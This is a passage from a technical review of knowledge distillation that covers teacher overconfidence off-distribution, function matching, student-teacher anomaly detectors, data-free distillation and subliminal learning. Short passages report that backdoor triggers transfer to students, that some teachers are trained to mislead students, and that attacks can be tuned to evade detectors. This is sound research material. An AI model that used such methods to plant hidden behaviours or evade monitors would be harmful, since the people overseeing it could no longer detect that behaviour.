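where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so for almost every $x$ the probability of one class approaches 1. With random noise as $x$, a CIFAR-10 classifier typically reached 99.9% confidence at $\alpha \approx 8$.

The two results concern different ways of moving away from the data. Scaling up an input lengthens its features and eventually stops changing their direction, while blurring an image or redrawing it as a sketch changes the direction. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and Pearce and colleagues argue that this makes it misleading about high-dimensional data. But the limit does not reliably prevent high confidence. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until the networks' confidence was high, then clipped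 the pixels back to the valid range. Their ordinarily trained networks still gave at least 98.7% of the clipped images a confidence above 95%.

In their measurements on ordinary images, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images and between 0.74 and 0.80 on four other image datasets. The OCS, which predicts the class frequencies, would have a confidence of 0.10. Predictions on unfamiliar images therefore moved toward the OCS but stayed much closer to the classifier's usual confident predictions.

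In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two results. They expect divergence in regression networks with unbounded outputs, no normalization and few input dimensions, and convergence toward a constant in networks with a softmax, normalization layers and high-dimensional inputs. They fitted $x^2$ on the interval from −3 to 3 with 15 small networks that used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The outputs of 14 networks kept growing beyond both ends of the interval. In the remaining network, every hidden unit had a positive input weight, so all the units' activations approached zero far to the left of the interval and the output returned to its bias. This is a one-dimensional version of the mechanism in Kang and colleagues' image networks.

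The softmax part of this account is less convincing. A softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but it does not keep them near the class frequencies, and the networks in Hein and colleagues' theorem also end in a softmax. It matters more whether the shifted input has strong components along the directions the weights respond to.

Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uniform predictions on noise and on the worst perturbations of that noise they could find. Its average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 0.764. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that replacing a single set of weights with an approximate probability distribution over the weights fixes overconfidence far from the training data, even when the approximation takes little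 compute.

### Inputs that don't weaken the signal

Kang and colleagues report an exception for adversarial examples. When they attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with a one-step method, the attacked images produced larger activations than clean ones throughout the network, and the predictions were further from the OCS. They suggest that the attack aligns features more closely with the weights. If so, a teacher's soft label for an attacked image is likely to be confident and wrong.

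Ordinary corruptions can do the same. A network that predicted age from photographs of faces followed the usual pattern under blur, but speckle-like impulse noise increased its activations and made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Evidence for this shrinkage in other networks is mixed. *DAVIS* (2026), a method for detecting off-distribution inputs, reports that the mean, spread and maximum of activations are higher for familiar inputs in most feature dimensions. But *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in many pretrained ImageNet models, photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes had longer final feature vectors than ImageNet photographs. Noise and other images very far from the training data tended to have shorter ones.

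The studies may disagree partly because they measured different quantities. Müller and Hein measured the length of $\phi(x)$, while Kang and colleagues measured the length of $W\phi(x)$, which can be small even when $\phi(x)$ is long. Feature length alone would therefore be an unsafe way to judge whether an input is close to the teacher's training data.

Short features also make the Mahalanobis detectors described earlier less reliable. When Müller and Hein halved the length of the off-distribution features in one model, the detector classified all of them as in-distribution. Dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the distance considerably improved detection in most of the 44 models they tested.

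Some unfamiliar inputs get the same features as familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues measured how often a classifier is more uncertain about an unfamiliar image than a familiar one. For networks trained from scratch on five datasets, they attributed 7.4 percentage points of the shortfall from 100% to this overlap in features and 4.2 to overconfident extrapolation. Both problems nearly disappeared in pretrained networks that they fine-tuned. This favors large pretrained teachers, although those tests used unrelated datasets that were probably easy to tell apart.

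### Likely effects on a student

None of these studies trained a student on the shifted inputs, so the effects on distillation are inferred. Where a teacher's predictions have drifted toward the class frequencies, its soft labels are likely to be vague rather than wrong. The student learns to give roughly the same uncertain answer for many different images, which teaches it little about them but does less damage than a confident error. Raising the distillation temperature makes these labels even vaguer. At $T=2$, the soft label (0.39, 0.49, 0.12) in the third row of feature lengths above becomes (0.37, 0.42, 0.21).

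Uncertain soft labels can still mislead a student when the classes are unbalanced. In the example, a student that copied the teacher at $s = 0.1$ would learn to call the fox a cat. Giving these labels less weight would reduce the problem, but it would also weaken some good labels for images that really are ambiguous, and it would not catch confident errors on attacked images.

A fine-tuned language model's default answer may reflect only part of its training set. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions, but were all B or C for questions beyond the model's knowledge. On new questions that it could not answer, the fine-tuned model's predictions approached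 an even split between B and C. A student of such a teacher could inherit this preference for B and C, which has nothing to do with the question.

Shrinking features probably harm feature matching more than they harm training on soft labels. If the teacher's features for a group of shifted images shrink to a tenth of their usual length, the squared distances between them shrink to a hundredth. A student that outputs the group's average feature for every image in the group then has very little loss on those images, and familiar images dominate the training. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme form of this shrinkage, in which the features of off-distribution inputs cluster around a single point.

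A feature vector that only shrinks loses no information, because dividing it by its length restores the original scale. But rescaling can't recover what earlier weight matrices have filtered out, and it amplifies any noise in the remaining signal. Features shrink most in the later layers, so for heavily shifted inputs a student may get more useful targets from an earlier teacher layer.

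## Distilling with images from outside the teacher's training domain

Students often fail to copy their teachers even on images from the teacher's training domain, and any experiment with images from outside it has to account for that. Stanton and colleagues measured this failure in detail, found it even when student and teacher had the same architecture, and tried to remove it by changing the distillation images.

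### How closely students match their teachers

Besides the KL divergence, they measured agreement, the share of $n$ held-out images on which the two networks' top classes coincide:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_k p_T(k\mid x_i)=\arg\max_k p_S(k\mid x_i)\Big\}$$

Two accurate networks agree wherever both are right, so high agreement between a student and its teacher doesn't prove that the student has copied anything. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled another student from an unrelated teacher. That student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did.

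Distillation did produce close copies of the teacher in an easy case. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 MNIST digits, and the distillation set combined all 60,000 MNIST training images with up to 697,932 from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters. With enough of these images, agreement between student and teacher exceeded 99%.

On CIFAR-100, with a 56-layer network as both teacher and student, agreement between the two stayed below 80% even with generated images added. The student's accuracy fell as agreement rose, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and the student's accuracy rose together.

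Other changes to the images helped only a little or made results worse. With a five-network teacher and a temperature of 4, ordinary crops and flips gave 84.5% agreement, and blended images gave 86%. Adding noise images or photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset made every measure worse than the baseline. Stanton and colleagues also tested new images from the teacher's own domain by training teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and distilling on the other half. This raised agreement slightly, to about 85% at best, but the students were less accurate than those distilled on the half that the teacher had already seen.

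They blame optimization because the students did not match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. With rotations, vertical flips and color changes combined, agreement on those images fell to 60% between a teacher and student with the same architecture. Longer training helped, but slowly. In a simplified experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement rose from 78.95% after 300 passes through the data (epochs) to 83.3% after 5,000.

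A perfect solution existed in that experiment, namely the teacher's own weights. Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of the teacher's weights $\theta_T$ and random weights $\theta_R$:

$$\theta_S=\lambda\,\theta_T+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_R$$

At $\lambda \le 0.25$, training converged to a worse solution that disagreed with the teacher. At $\lambda = 0.375$, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that limited capacity did not cause the disagreement, at least for these networks.

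It also suggests that unusual images reveal more of what the teacher computes but are harder to fit. Combining rotations, flips and color changes gave the lowest student-teacher agreement on the distillation images but higher agreement on test images than some milder changes did. Incomplete copying can still be useful, since *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement never reached 100% but correlated strongly with how much the student gained from distillation.

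### Function matching

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, treat distillation as matching the teacher's function on as many inputs as possible. On this view, even a badly distorted image is useful if the teacher and student see the same version. Their recipe uses no true labels. It gives both networks the same crop of each image, blends random pairs of images in proportions drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and trains the student for far longer than usual.

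A common shortcut is to compute the teacher's outputs once, in advance, and reuse them while the student sees varying crops. This worked much worse. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 student whose teacher, about ten times as expensive to run, reached 83.0%:

| Epochs | Outputs computed in advance | Same crop | Same crop and blended images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 76.45% | 78.05% | 78.00% |
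| 300 | 77.76% | 80.08% | 80.30% |
| 1,200 | 78.11% | 81.15% | 81.54% |
| 9,600 | 76.95% | 81.76% | 82.31% |

Blending helped only in longer runs. On a flower dataset with just 1,020 training photographs, the student's accuracy rose from 77.51% after 1,000 epochs to 96.93% after a million, close to the teacher's 97.82%.

Beyer and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often the student agreed with its teacher, so these results do not necessarily contradict Stanton and colleagues. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, student and teacher both scored about 91%, but they could have agreed on as few as 82% of the images if they made their mistakes on different images. On photographs of food, the best student beat its teacher, 87.20% to 86.24%, so the two cannot have agreed on every image.

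They also distilled with images from other datasets. A student trained only on photographs of food, with soft labels from a teacher that classifies pets, learned to recognize pet breeds with roughly 30% accuracy, compared with less than 3% for guessing. Images from ImageNet, which overlap with the pet photographs, worked as well or nearly as well as the pet photographs, but sometimes needed even longer training. Tests with a teacher that classifies scenes gave similar results.

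When a soft label for an image of food assigns probabilities to cat and dog breeds, it contains no correct information about the food. It doesn't meet the earlier definition of a reliable target, yet the student learned from it. The label still reflects how the teacher responds to certain shapes, colors and textures, and some of those responses are probably also useful for classifying pets.

House-number images did harm in experiments by Stanton and colleagues, which is consistent with this. They added these unrelated images to a distillation set that already contained familiar ones, and trained for only 300 epochs. Beyer and colleagues used unrelated images alone, and these also did much worse than familiar ones. Unrelated images therefore seem worth using only when nothing closer to the teacher's training domain is available.

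### Replacing the teacher with a uniform target

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, asked whether the benefits of distillation come from the teacher at all. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. In one control, they kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's soft label with equal probabilities for every class. Another control used no distillation. The table gives the accuracy for one teacher in each setting, with the best of three weights on the distillation term:

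| Data and student | No distillation | Uniform target | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, same architecture as teacher | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| TinyImageNet, same architecture, augmented teacher | 64.0% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Shakespeare text, same architecture | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 68.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% |

A uniform target discourages overconfidence, which helped more than the teacher did in the first two settings but less in the other two.

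Mason-Williams and colleagues then looked at what students copied. They split the test inputs into those the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong, and compared agreement on each part with a control:

$$\Delta_{\text{right}}=A_{\text{right}}(S)-A_{\text{right}}(C),\qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong}}=A_{\text{wrong}}(S)-A_{\text{wrong}}(C)$$

Here $A$ is the rate of agreement with the teacher, $S$ is the distilled student and $C$ is the best control. Where distillation clearly made the student more like its teacher, agreement increased more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the increase reached 10 percentage points on wrong answers and just over 2 on right ones. Matching hidden layers instead of outputs gave the same pattern.

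A higher temperature did not filter out the errors. With a smaller student of the same language model, raising $T$ from 1 to 4 cut the largest increase on wrong answers from 6.32 to 2.20 points, but it also cut the increase on right answers from 1.85 to 0.11 points.

The loss explains how mistakes pass to the student. If the distillation term has weight $\alpha$ and the true labels have weight $1-\alpha$, the gradient with respect to the student's logit for a wrong class $k$ is, at $T=1$,

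$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_S(k)-\alpha\,p_T(k)$$

The more probability the teacher gives to the wrong class, the more training raises the student's probability for it. Mason-Williams and colleagues deliberately trained a teacher on text in which "tha" replaced "the". After the letters "th", a student with $\alpha = 0.9$ produced "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times on average. Models trained without distillation produced "tha" 106 times and "the" 665 times.

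Neither finding seriously weakens the function-matching view. Uniform targets cannot explain how a student learned about pets from photographs of food, because that student had no true labels and uniform targets would have left it guessing. The control also did well partly because some teachers' soft labels added almost nothing to the true labels. An ordinary TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its soft labels for them were nearly the same as the true ones. Blended and unfamiliar images avoid this problem because the teacher has not memorized an answer for them.

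Successful copying would produce this asymmetry. If a control agrees with the teacher on 95% of the images the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, a perfect copy would gain 5 points on the first group and 60 on the second. The finding still undermines the assumption that a closer match makes a better student, especially on off-distribution inputs, where teachers are wrong more often. But Mason-Williams and colleagues measured agreement only on ordinary test sets. The "tha" student is a good example of why, as *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues, a retained benchmark score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

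### What students inherit on inputs they never saw

A student can also resemble its teacher on kinds of input it didn't see during distillation. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2023), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, compared distilled students with students trained independently, mostly on ImageNet. They tested soft labels, feature matching at a middle layer, and a contrastive method that pulls together the teacher's and student's features for the same image.

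One teacher was trained to ignore changes in color. It gave an image and its recolored version the same class 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained independently. A student distilled from this teacher with soft labels reached 82.1%, although it had never seen the recolored images. Students of a teacher without the color training scored considerably lower, so most of the gain came from the first teacher's insensitivity to color. Training the student to match a middle layer of the teacher improved its score little, while matching deeper layers helped more.

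Distillation also passed on some of the teacher's vulnerabilities. Adversarial images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher also fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time and a distilled one 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar pair of networks, images made to attack an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often, so distillation had not made the student weaker in general.

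On sketches, silhouettes and other altered versions of ImageNet images, distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher in almost every case. For images reduced to their edges, agreement rose from 12% to at least 30% with some methods. Agreement on ordinary ImageNet images hardly changed, but the independent student already agreed with the teacher on at least 75% of them. Shared mistakes count as agreement, so these figures don't show that the students got better at recognizing sketches.

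Ojha and colleagues explain the inheritance with a linear example. Suppose the teacher computes $z=w^\top x+b$ from an input of $m$ numbers. A true label specifies only the correct sign of $z$, which many different classifiers can produce. Each exact teacher output gives an equation for $w$ and $b$, and $m+1$ of these equations determine both if the inputs are in general position. The student then matches the teacher on every input, whatever domain the training inputs came from. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but the example helps explain why a student can learn something about pets from photographs of food.

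They tested this on digits, with a teacher trained on plain digits, digits on colored backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, and a student trained only on plain ones. They compared pairs of networks by measuring how much the networks' predicted classes overlapped on planes through random triples of images. For colored digits, the overlap with the teacher was 0.42 for a student trained independently, 0.67 for one trained with soft labels and 0.80 for one trained with feature matching. The teacher had trained on colored digits, so this result shows how far its knowledge can transfer to a student that hadn't, but not whether the teacher is reliable on inputs that are new to it.

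The same mechanism can transmit bias. A teacher that classified gender from faces did relatively poorly on one racial group. Its student was trained on data chosen to give even results across groups. Distillation improved the student's overall accuracy but helped that group less. Students inherited less when their architecture differed from the teacher's, and a convolutional student did not pick up a transformer teacher's adversarial weaknesses.

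### Disagreement as a detector

A student trained on only a narrow set of images will usually differ from its teacher on other images, even if it inherits some of the teacher's behavior. *Uninformed Students* (Bergmann, Fauser et al., 2019) uses this difference to find defects in manufactured products. The teacher learned from ImageNet to compute features for small image patches. Several students with the same architecture then learn to predict these features, using only photographs of flawless products.

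For each pixel of a new image, let $t$ be the teacher's normalized feature vector, $s_1,\dots,s_M$ the students' predictions and $\bar{s}$ their average. The detector uses two quantities:

$$e=\|\bar{s}-t\|^2,\qquad v=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|s_i-\bar{s}\|^2$$

The error $e$ grows when the students miss the teacher's features, and the variance $v$ grows when they differ from one another. The anomaly score rescales each by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on flawless images and adds them:

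$$\text{score}=\frac{e-\mu_e}{\sigma_e}+\frac{v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Bergmann and colleagues' method averaged 0.857 on MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 kinds of objects and textures. The score measures how well the flagged regions cover the real defects, and 1 is perfect. The next best method scored 0.790. To detect a scratch, the method only needs the teacher's features to change in a way that the students have not learned to predict, so the features don't have to be correct.

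The method fails if the students copy the teacher too well. *EfficientAD* (Batzner, Heckler and König, 2023) observed that more training images can help a student imitate the teacher on defects, which makes detection worse. *A Masked Reverse Knowledge Distillation Method Incorporating Global and Local Information* (2025) calls this overgeneralization and finds it a risk when defects differ only slightly from normal images. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to restrict what the student can represent by making it reconstruct the teacher's features through a bottleneck.

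Batzner and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their student learns only from the feature values it currently predicts worst, and it also sees a random ImageNet image $P$ at each step:

$$L=L_{\text{hard}}+\frac{1}{CWH}\sum_{c}\|S(P)_c\|^2$$

$L_{\text{hard}}$ is the loss on those worst-predicted values, $S(P)_c$ is channel $c$ of the student's features, and $C$, $W$ and $H$ are the number of channels and the width and height of the feature map. The extra term pushes the student's features toward zero on ImageNet images, where the teacher's are not zero. Batzner and colleagues thus use unrelated images to keep the student from matching its teacher more widely, whereas Beyer and colleagues used them to encourage that match. The idea remains in use. For example, *MADJEPA* (2026) distills a student only on normal medical images and relies on the student diverging from the teacher on abnormal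 ones.

In the master's thesis *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, Rojas (2025) applied the same score to adversarial images. The teacher was the classifier under attack, and ten smaller students learned its features from clean images. On MNIST and SVHN, the score rose above the alarm threshold before one-step attacks greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it crossed the threshold only at perturbations between 8/255 and 16/255, when accuracy had already dropped.

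Rojas chose students with a different architecture, partly so that they would not imitate the teacher on attacked images. Ojha and colleagues' findings support this choice, because a student that inherits the teacher's weaknesses may shift along with it under attack and keep the score low. An attacker can also aim for this directly by optimizing against the classifier and the detector together. When Rojas tested such attacks on SVHN, about 20% succeeded, while attacks on three competing detectors almost always did. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these attacks usually evaded every detector in the comparison.

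## Distilling with generated images and noise

Data-free distillation trains a student on synthetic images when the teacher's training images are unavailable, for instance because they are private. A generator network turns random vectors into images, and the student learns to match the teacher on them. The content of these images depends on the generator's training objective. Common objectives reward either confident teacher outputs or disagreement between teacher and student, and both can favor images for which the teacher's output is meaningless.

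### Images that make the teacher confident

*Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019) rewards confidence. The generator produces a batch of images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the frozen teacher classifies them, and gradient descent adjusts the generator to lower

$$L_G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log\max_k p_T(k\mid x_i)-\alpha\,\|h_T(x_i)\|_1\Big]-\beta\,H(\bar p_T)$$

Here $h_T$ denotes the teacher's features, $\bar p_T$ is its average prediction over the batch, $H$ is entropy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first term falls as the teacher becomes more confident. The second rewards strong activations, which real training images tend to produce. The third favors batches that cover all classes evenly, because the generator could otherwise produce the same confidently classified image every time.

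The student trains on the teacher's soft labels for these images. In the main test, the teacher reached 95.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.84% on CIFAR-100, and the students had about half as many parameters:

| Student's training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real images with true labels, no teacher | 93.92% | 76.53% |
| Generated images | 92.22% | 74.47% |
| Real images from a similar dataset | 90.65% | 69.88% |
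| Gaussian noise | 14.89% | 1.44% |

The student learned nearly as much from generated images as from real ones, and almost nothing from noise. But these accuracies don't show that the generated images had recognizable content. The unrecognizable but confidently labeled images that Nguyen and colleagues found would satisfy the first term just as well. Strong activations don't reliably indicate recognizable content either, because adversarial examples can also produce them.

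### Images on which teacher and student disagree

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, instead trained the generator to find images on which the student matches the teacher poorly. Let $D(x)$ be the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions for an image $x$, and let $u$ be a random vector. Training alternates between

$$\max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[D(G(u))\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[D(G(u))\big]$$

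The first step adjusts the generator $G$ to increase the disagreement between teacher and student, and the second adjusts the student $S$ to reduce it. As the student learns to match the teacher on one kind of image, the generator has to produce other kinds to keep the disagreement high. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) uses the same two steps but measures disagreement by the mean absolute difference between the outputs.

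Micaelli and Storkey report that their student closely approximated its teacher on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it beat the best earlier methods that used 100 real images per class. It also matched its teacher near the decision boundaries much better than a student distilled with real data did.

The weakness of this objective is that it depends only on the size of the disagreement. If the teacher's answer to some strange image is arbitrary, the student has no way to predict it, so the disagreement is large and the generator gets a high reward. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) warns that strong disagreement may only mark outliers. Its method, CMI, therefore rewards disagreement only on images that both networks assign to the same class:

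$$-D(x)\;\mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_k p_T(k\mid x)=\arg\max_k p_S(k\mid x)\Big\}$$

The generator minimizes this loss, which pushes it toward images near a decision boundary. The condition filters out some outliers, but the two networks can still assign the same class to an image that shows nothing.

Meaningless inputs can still be useful, as the function-matching experiments suggested. In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), a student trained on nonsensical generated text reached 65.1% accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A simpler generator that repeated a few frequent words gave 56.3%, so the variety of the text seems to have helped.

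### Teachers that mislead outside their domain

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, studied a case in which the meaningless answers are known in advance. A non-transferable teacher works normally in one domain but deliberately fails in another, which can protect its owner against unauthorized use. Its training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{in}}-\min\big(1,\ \alpha\,L_{\text{out}}\,L_{\text{feat}}\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

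$L_{\text{in}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the home domain. $L_{\text{out}}$ and $L_{\text{feat}}$ measure the distance between the two domains' outputs and features, which training increases. $L_{\text{cls}}$ trains the teacher to assign every image from the outside domain to one decoy class. One such teacher classified 91.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and assigned all digit images to the decoy class.

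Two parts of data-free distillation draw the generator toward the outside domain. One is the disagreement objective. Once the student matches the teacher on home images, the largest disagreements are on outside images, where the teacher behaves completely differently. The other is a term that many methods add to make generated images more realistic. Batch normalization layers store the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the activations at layer $l$ during the teacher's training. The generator is penalized when the statistics of its own images, $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$, differ from these:

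$$L_{\text{bn}}=\sum_l \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_l,\hat\sigma_l^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_l,\sigma_l^2)\big)$$

For an ordinary teacher, this favors images that resemble its training data. A non-transferable teacher trains on batches that are half home and half outside images, so its stored statistics reflect a mixture of the two.

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues run PGD against the teacher on each generated image and train the student only on those whose predicted class changes. Home images lie close to the boundaries between classes, so small perturbations usually change their class. Outside images form a distant cluster in which every image has the same class, and attacks rarely move them out of it. The full method, ATEsc, also pushes the student's predictions away from the teacher's on images whose predicted class stays the same.

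The table shows results for the teacher with CIFAR-10 as its home domain. DFQ and NAYER are two existing data-free methods:

| Student's training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Digits given the decoy class |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images | 82.2% | 30.0% |
| Real CIFAR-10 and digit images | 81.8% | 100.0% |
| DFQ | 57.4% | 85.8% |
| DFQ with sorting | 70.1% | 5.5% |
| DFQ with full ATEsc | 65.1% | 2.5% |
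| NAYER | 49.4% | 97.9% |
| NAYER with sorting | 61.2% | 6.3% |
| NAYER with full ATEsc | 59.0% | 3.6% |

Sorting helped most where distillation had failed completely. When the teacher and student had different architectures, with SVHN as the home domain and CIFAR-10 outside it, CMI and NAYER both produced students with 6.4% accuracy on SVHN, compared with 93.4% for the teacher. Sorting raised the students' accuracy to 91.3% with CMI and 91.2% with NAYER. The extra step in ATEsc further reduced the transfer of the decoy behavior but usually lowered accuracy in the home domain.

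Hong and colleagues blame the loss of home accuracy partly on a conflict between what the student must learn in the two domains. The results with real images suggest this conflict is small. Adding real digits to the CIFAR-10 images lowered the student's home accuracy by only 0.4 points, even though it learned the decoy behavior completely. In a similar test with photographs as the outside domain, home accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The quality of the generated images probably matters more, although images that blend the two domains could create a stronger conflict than real ones.

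Removing the batch normalization term supports this reading. The share of digits that NAYER's student assigned to the decoy class fell from 97.9% to 8.0%, so the term does draw the generator toward the outside domain. But the student's CIFAR-10 accuracy also fell, from 49.4% to 39.1%, and the generated images no longer resembled either the digits or real photographs.

The sorting rule is specific to this kind of teacher. Here, a prediction that withstands attack is a sign of a useless target, one that is stable but uninformative. In Hong and colleagues' tests, an ordinary teacher was easy to attack in both domains, so sorting would not separate the two domains. With an adversarially trained teacher, the rule might even discard the best images, because training made the predictions on those images stable.

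Sorting alone also failed against backdoors, where the outside domain consists of CIFAR-10 images with a trigger pattern added. In 11 of 12 settings, the student still assigned more than 96% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class. ATEsc lowered this share to between 2.2% and 68.5%. Hong and colleagues attribute the backdoor's transfer to intermediate images, which still produce the teacher's misleading response even though an attack can change them.

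These teachers were trained on the outside images, so the images are not strictly off-distribution for them. The study therefore shows that a generator can find a region of meaningless answers when someone has put one there, but not how often this happens with ordinary teachers.

A teacher can also be accurate on images from its own domain and still give soft labels that mislead students. In *Undistillable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to keep its top predictions correct while making the rest of its soft label as different as possible from a normal network's. On CIFAR-100, the altered teacher's accuracy was 77.42%, compared with 77.44% for the normal one. A small student reached 73.11% with the normal teacher, 69.12% with no teacher and 3.45% with the altered teacher.

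### Bringing attacked images back toward natural ones

If strange inputs make a teacher unreliable, one could try making them more natural first. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Discrete Adversarial Distillation, which does this to attacked images with a VQGAN. A VQGAN is an image model that encodes a picture as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook, then decodes the grid back into a picture. Because this VQGAN learned its codebook from natural images, the decoded picture should look more natural than the attacked one.

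The teacher is a large CLIP model. The method perturbs each ImageNet photograph $x$ to increase the teacher's loss, which gives $x'$, and passes the result through the VQGAN, written $Q$. It keeps $Q(x')$ only if the teacher still assigns it the true class. The student then minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x),y)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(Q(x'))\,\|\,p_S(Q(x'))\big)$$

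up to the weights on the terms. Because the attack depends only on the frozen teacher, the method can compute all the altered images once, in advance.

The next table compares transformer students on ordinary ImageNet images, artistic renditions, sketches, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that a ResNet50 misclassifies:

| Training | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
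| No teacher | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% |
| Teacher, unaltered images | 78.6% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| Teacher, VQGAN without attack | 80.9% | 49.3% | 34.9% | 24.0% |
| Attack and VQGAN, no teacher targets | 80.2% | 51.7% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| Full method | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 31.8% |

The full method did much better on all three shifted sets, and the gains depend on combining attacked images with the teacher's soft labels for them. Passing images through the VQGAN without an attack helped on ImageNet-A but made little difference on renditions and sketches.

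This is only weak evidence that bringing inputs back toward natural images helps. Zhou and colleagues did not test the teacher's soft labels on attacked images that hadn't passed through the VQGAN, so the benefit of that step is unknown. They also discarded every image the teacher misclassified, which alone would make the targets more reliable. This filter needs true labels, which data-free distillation doesn't have.

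Replacing the VQGAN with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, reduced accuracy to 45.9% on renditions and 33.4% on sketches, both lower than after distillation with unaltered images. Looking natural is evidently not enough for generated images to improve distillation, although the generic text prompt may have changed their content.

The method also doesn't make the students resistant to adversarial attacks. Their accuracy was 0% against AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. Zhou and colleagues explain that the VQGAN step removes the original adversarial perturbation from the image. The student therefore never trains on the kind of input it would face under attack.

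### Learning digits from noise

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an experiment in which a student learns to recognize digits from meaningless inputs and targets, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), their student reached more than 50% accuracy on MNIST. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

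The network has two hidden layers and 13 outputs, ten for the digit classes and three extra ones that don't correspond to any class. The teacher and student start from the same random weights. The teacher trains on MNIST using only the ten class outputs, so its three extra outputs change only because the hidden layers beneath them change. The student trains on 60,000 images of random noise to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Its training uses no digit images, labels or class outputs.

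Kitkana and Arora then tested the student's class outputs on real digits. Its accuracy averaged 55.28%, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%.

The student must start from the same weights as the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which the student reached 75.16% accuracy when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.52% when it did not. Training only the student's hidden layers gave 73.11%, while training only its extra outputs gave 8.37%. The student therefore improves because its hidden layers change in a way that suits the class outputs, which keep their initial weights.

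Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains this for a single small gradient step from shared weights $\theta_0$. The argument is short if the student minimizes half the squared difference between the extra outputs. Suppose the teacher's step on the digit task is

$$\Delta_T=-\eta_T\,\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0)$$

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the weights, computed for one noise image at $\theta_0$. The teacher's step changes its extra outputs by about $J\Delta_T$. The student has not moved yet, so this change is the whole difference between the two networks' outputs. One gradient step to reduce it moves the student's weights by

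$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

and the resulting change in the student's loss on digits is approximately

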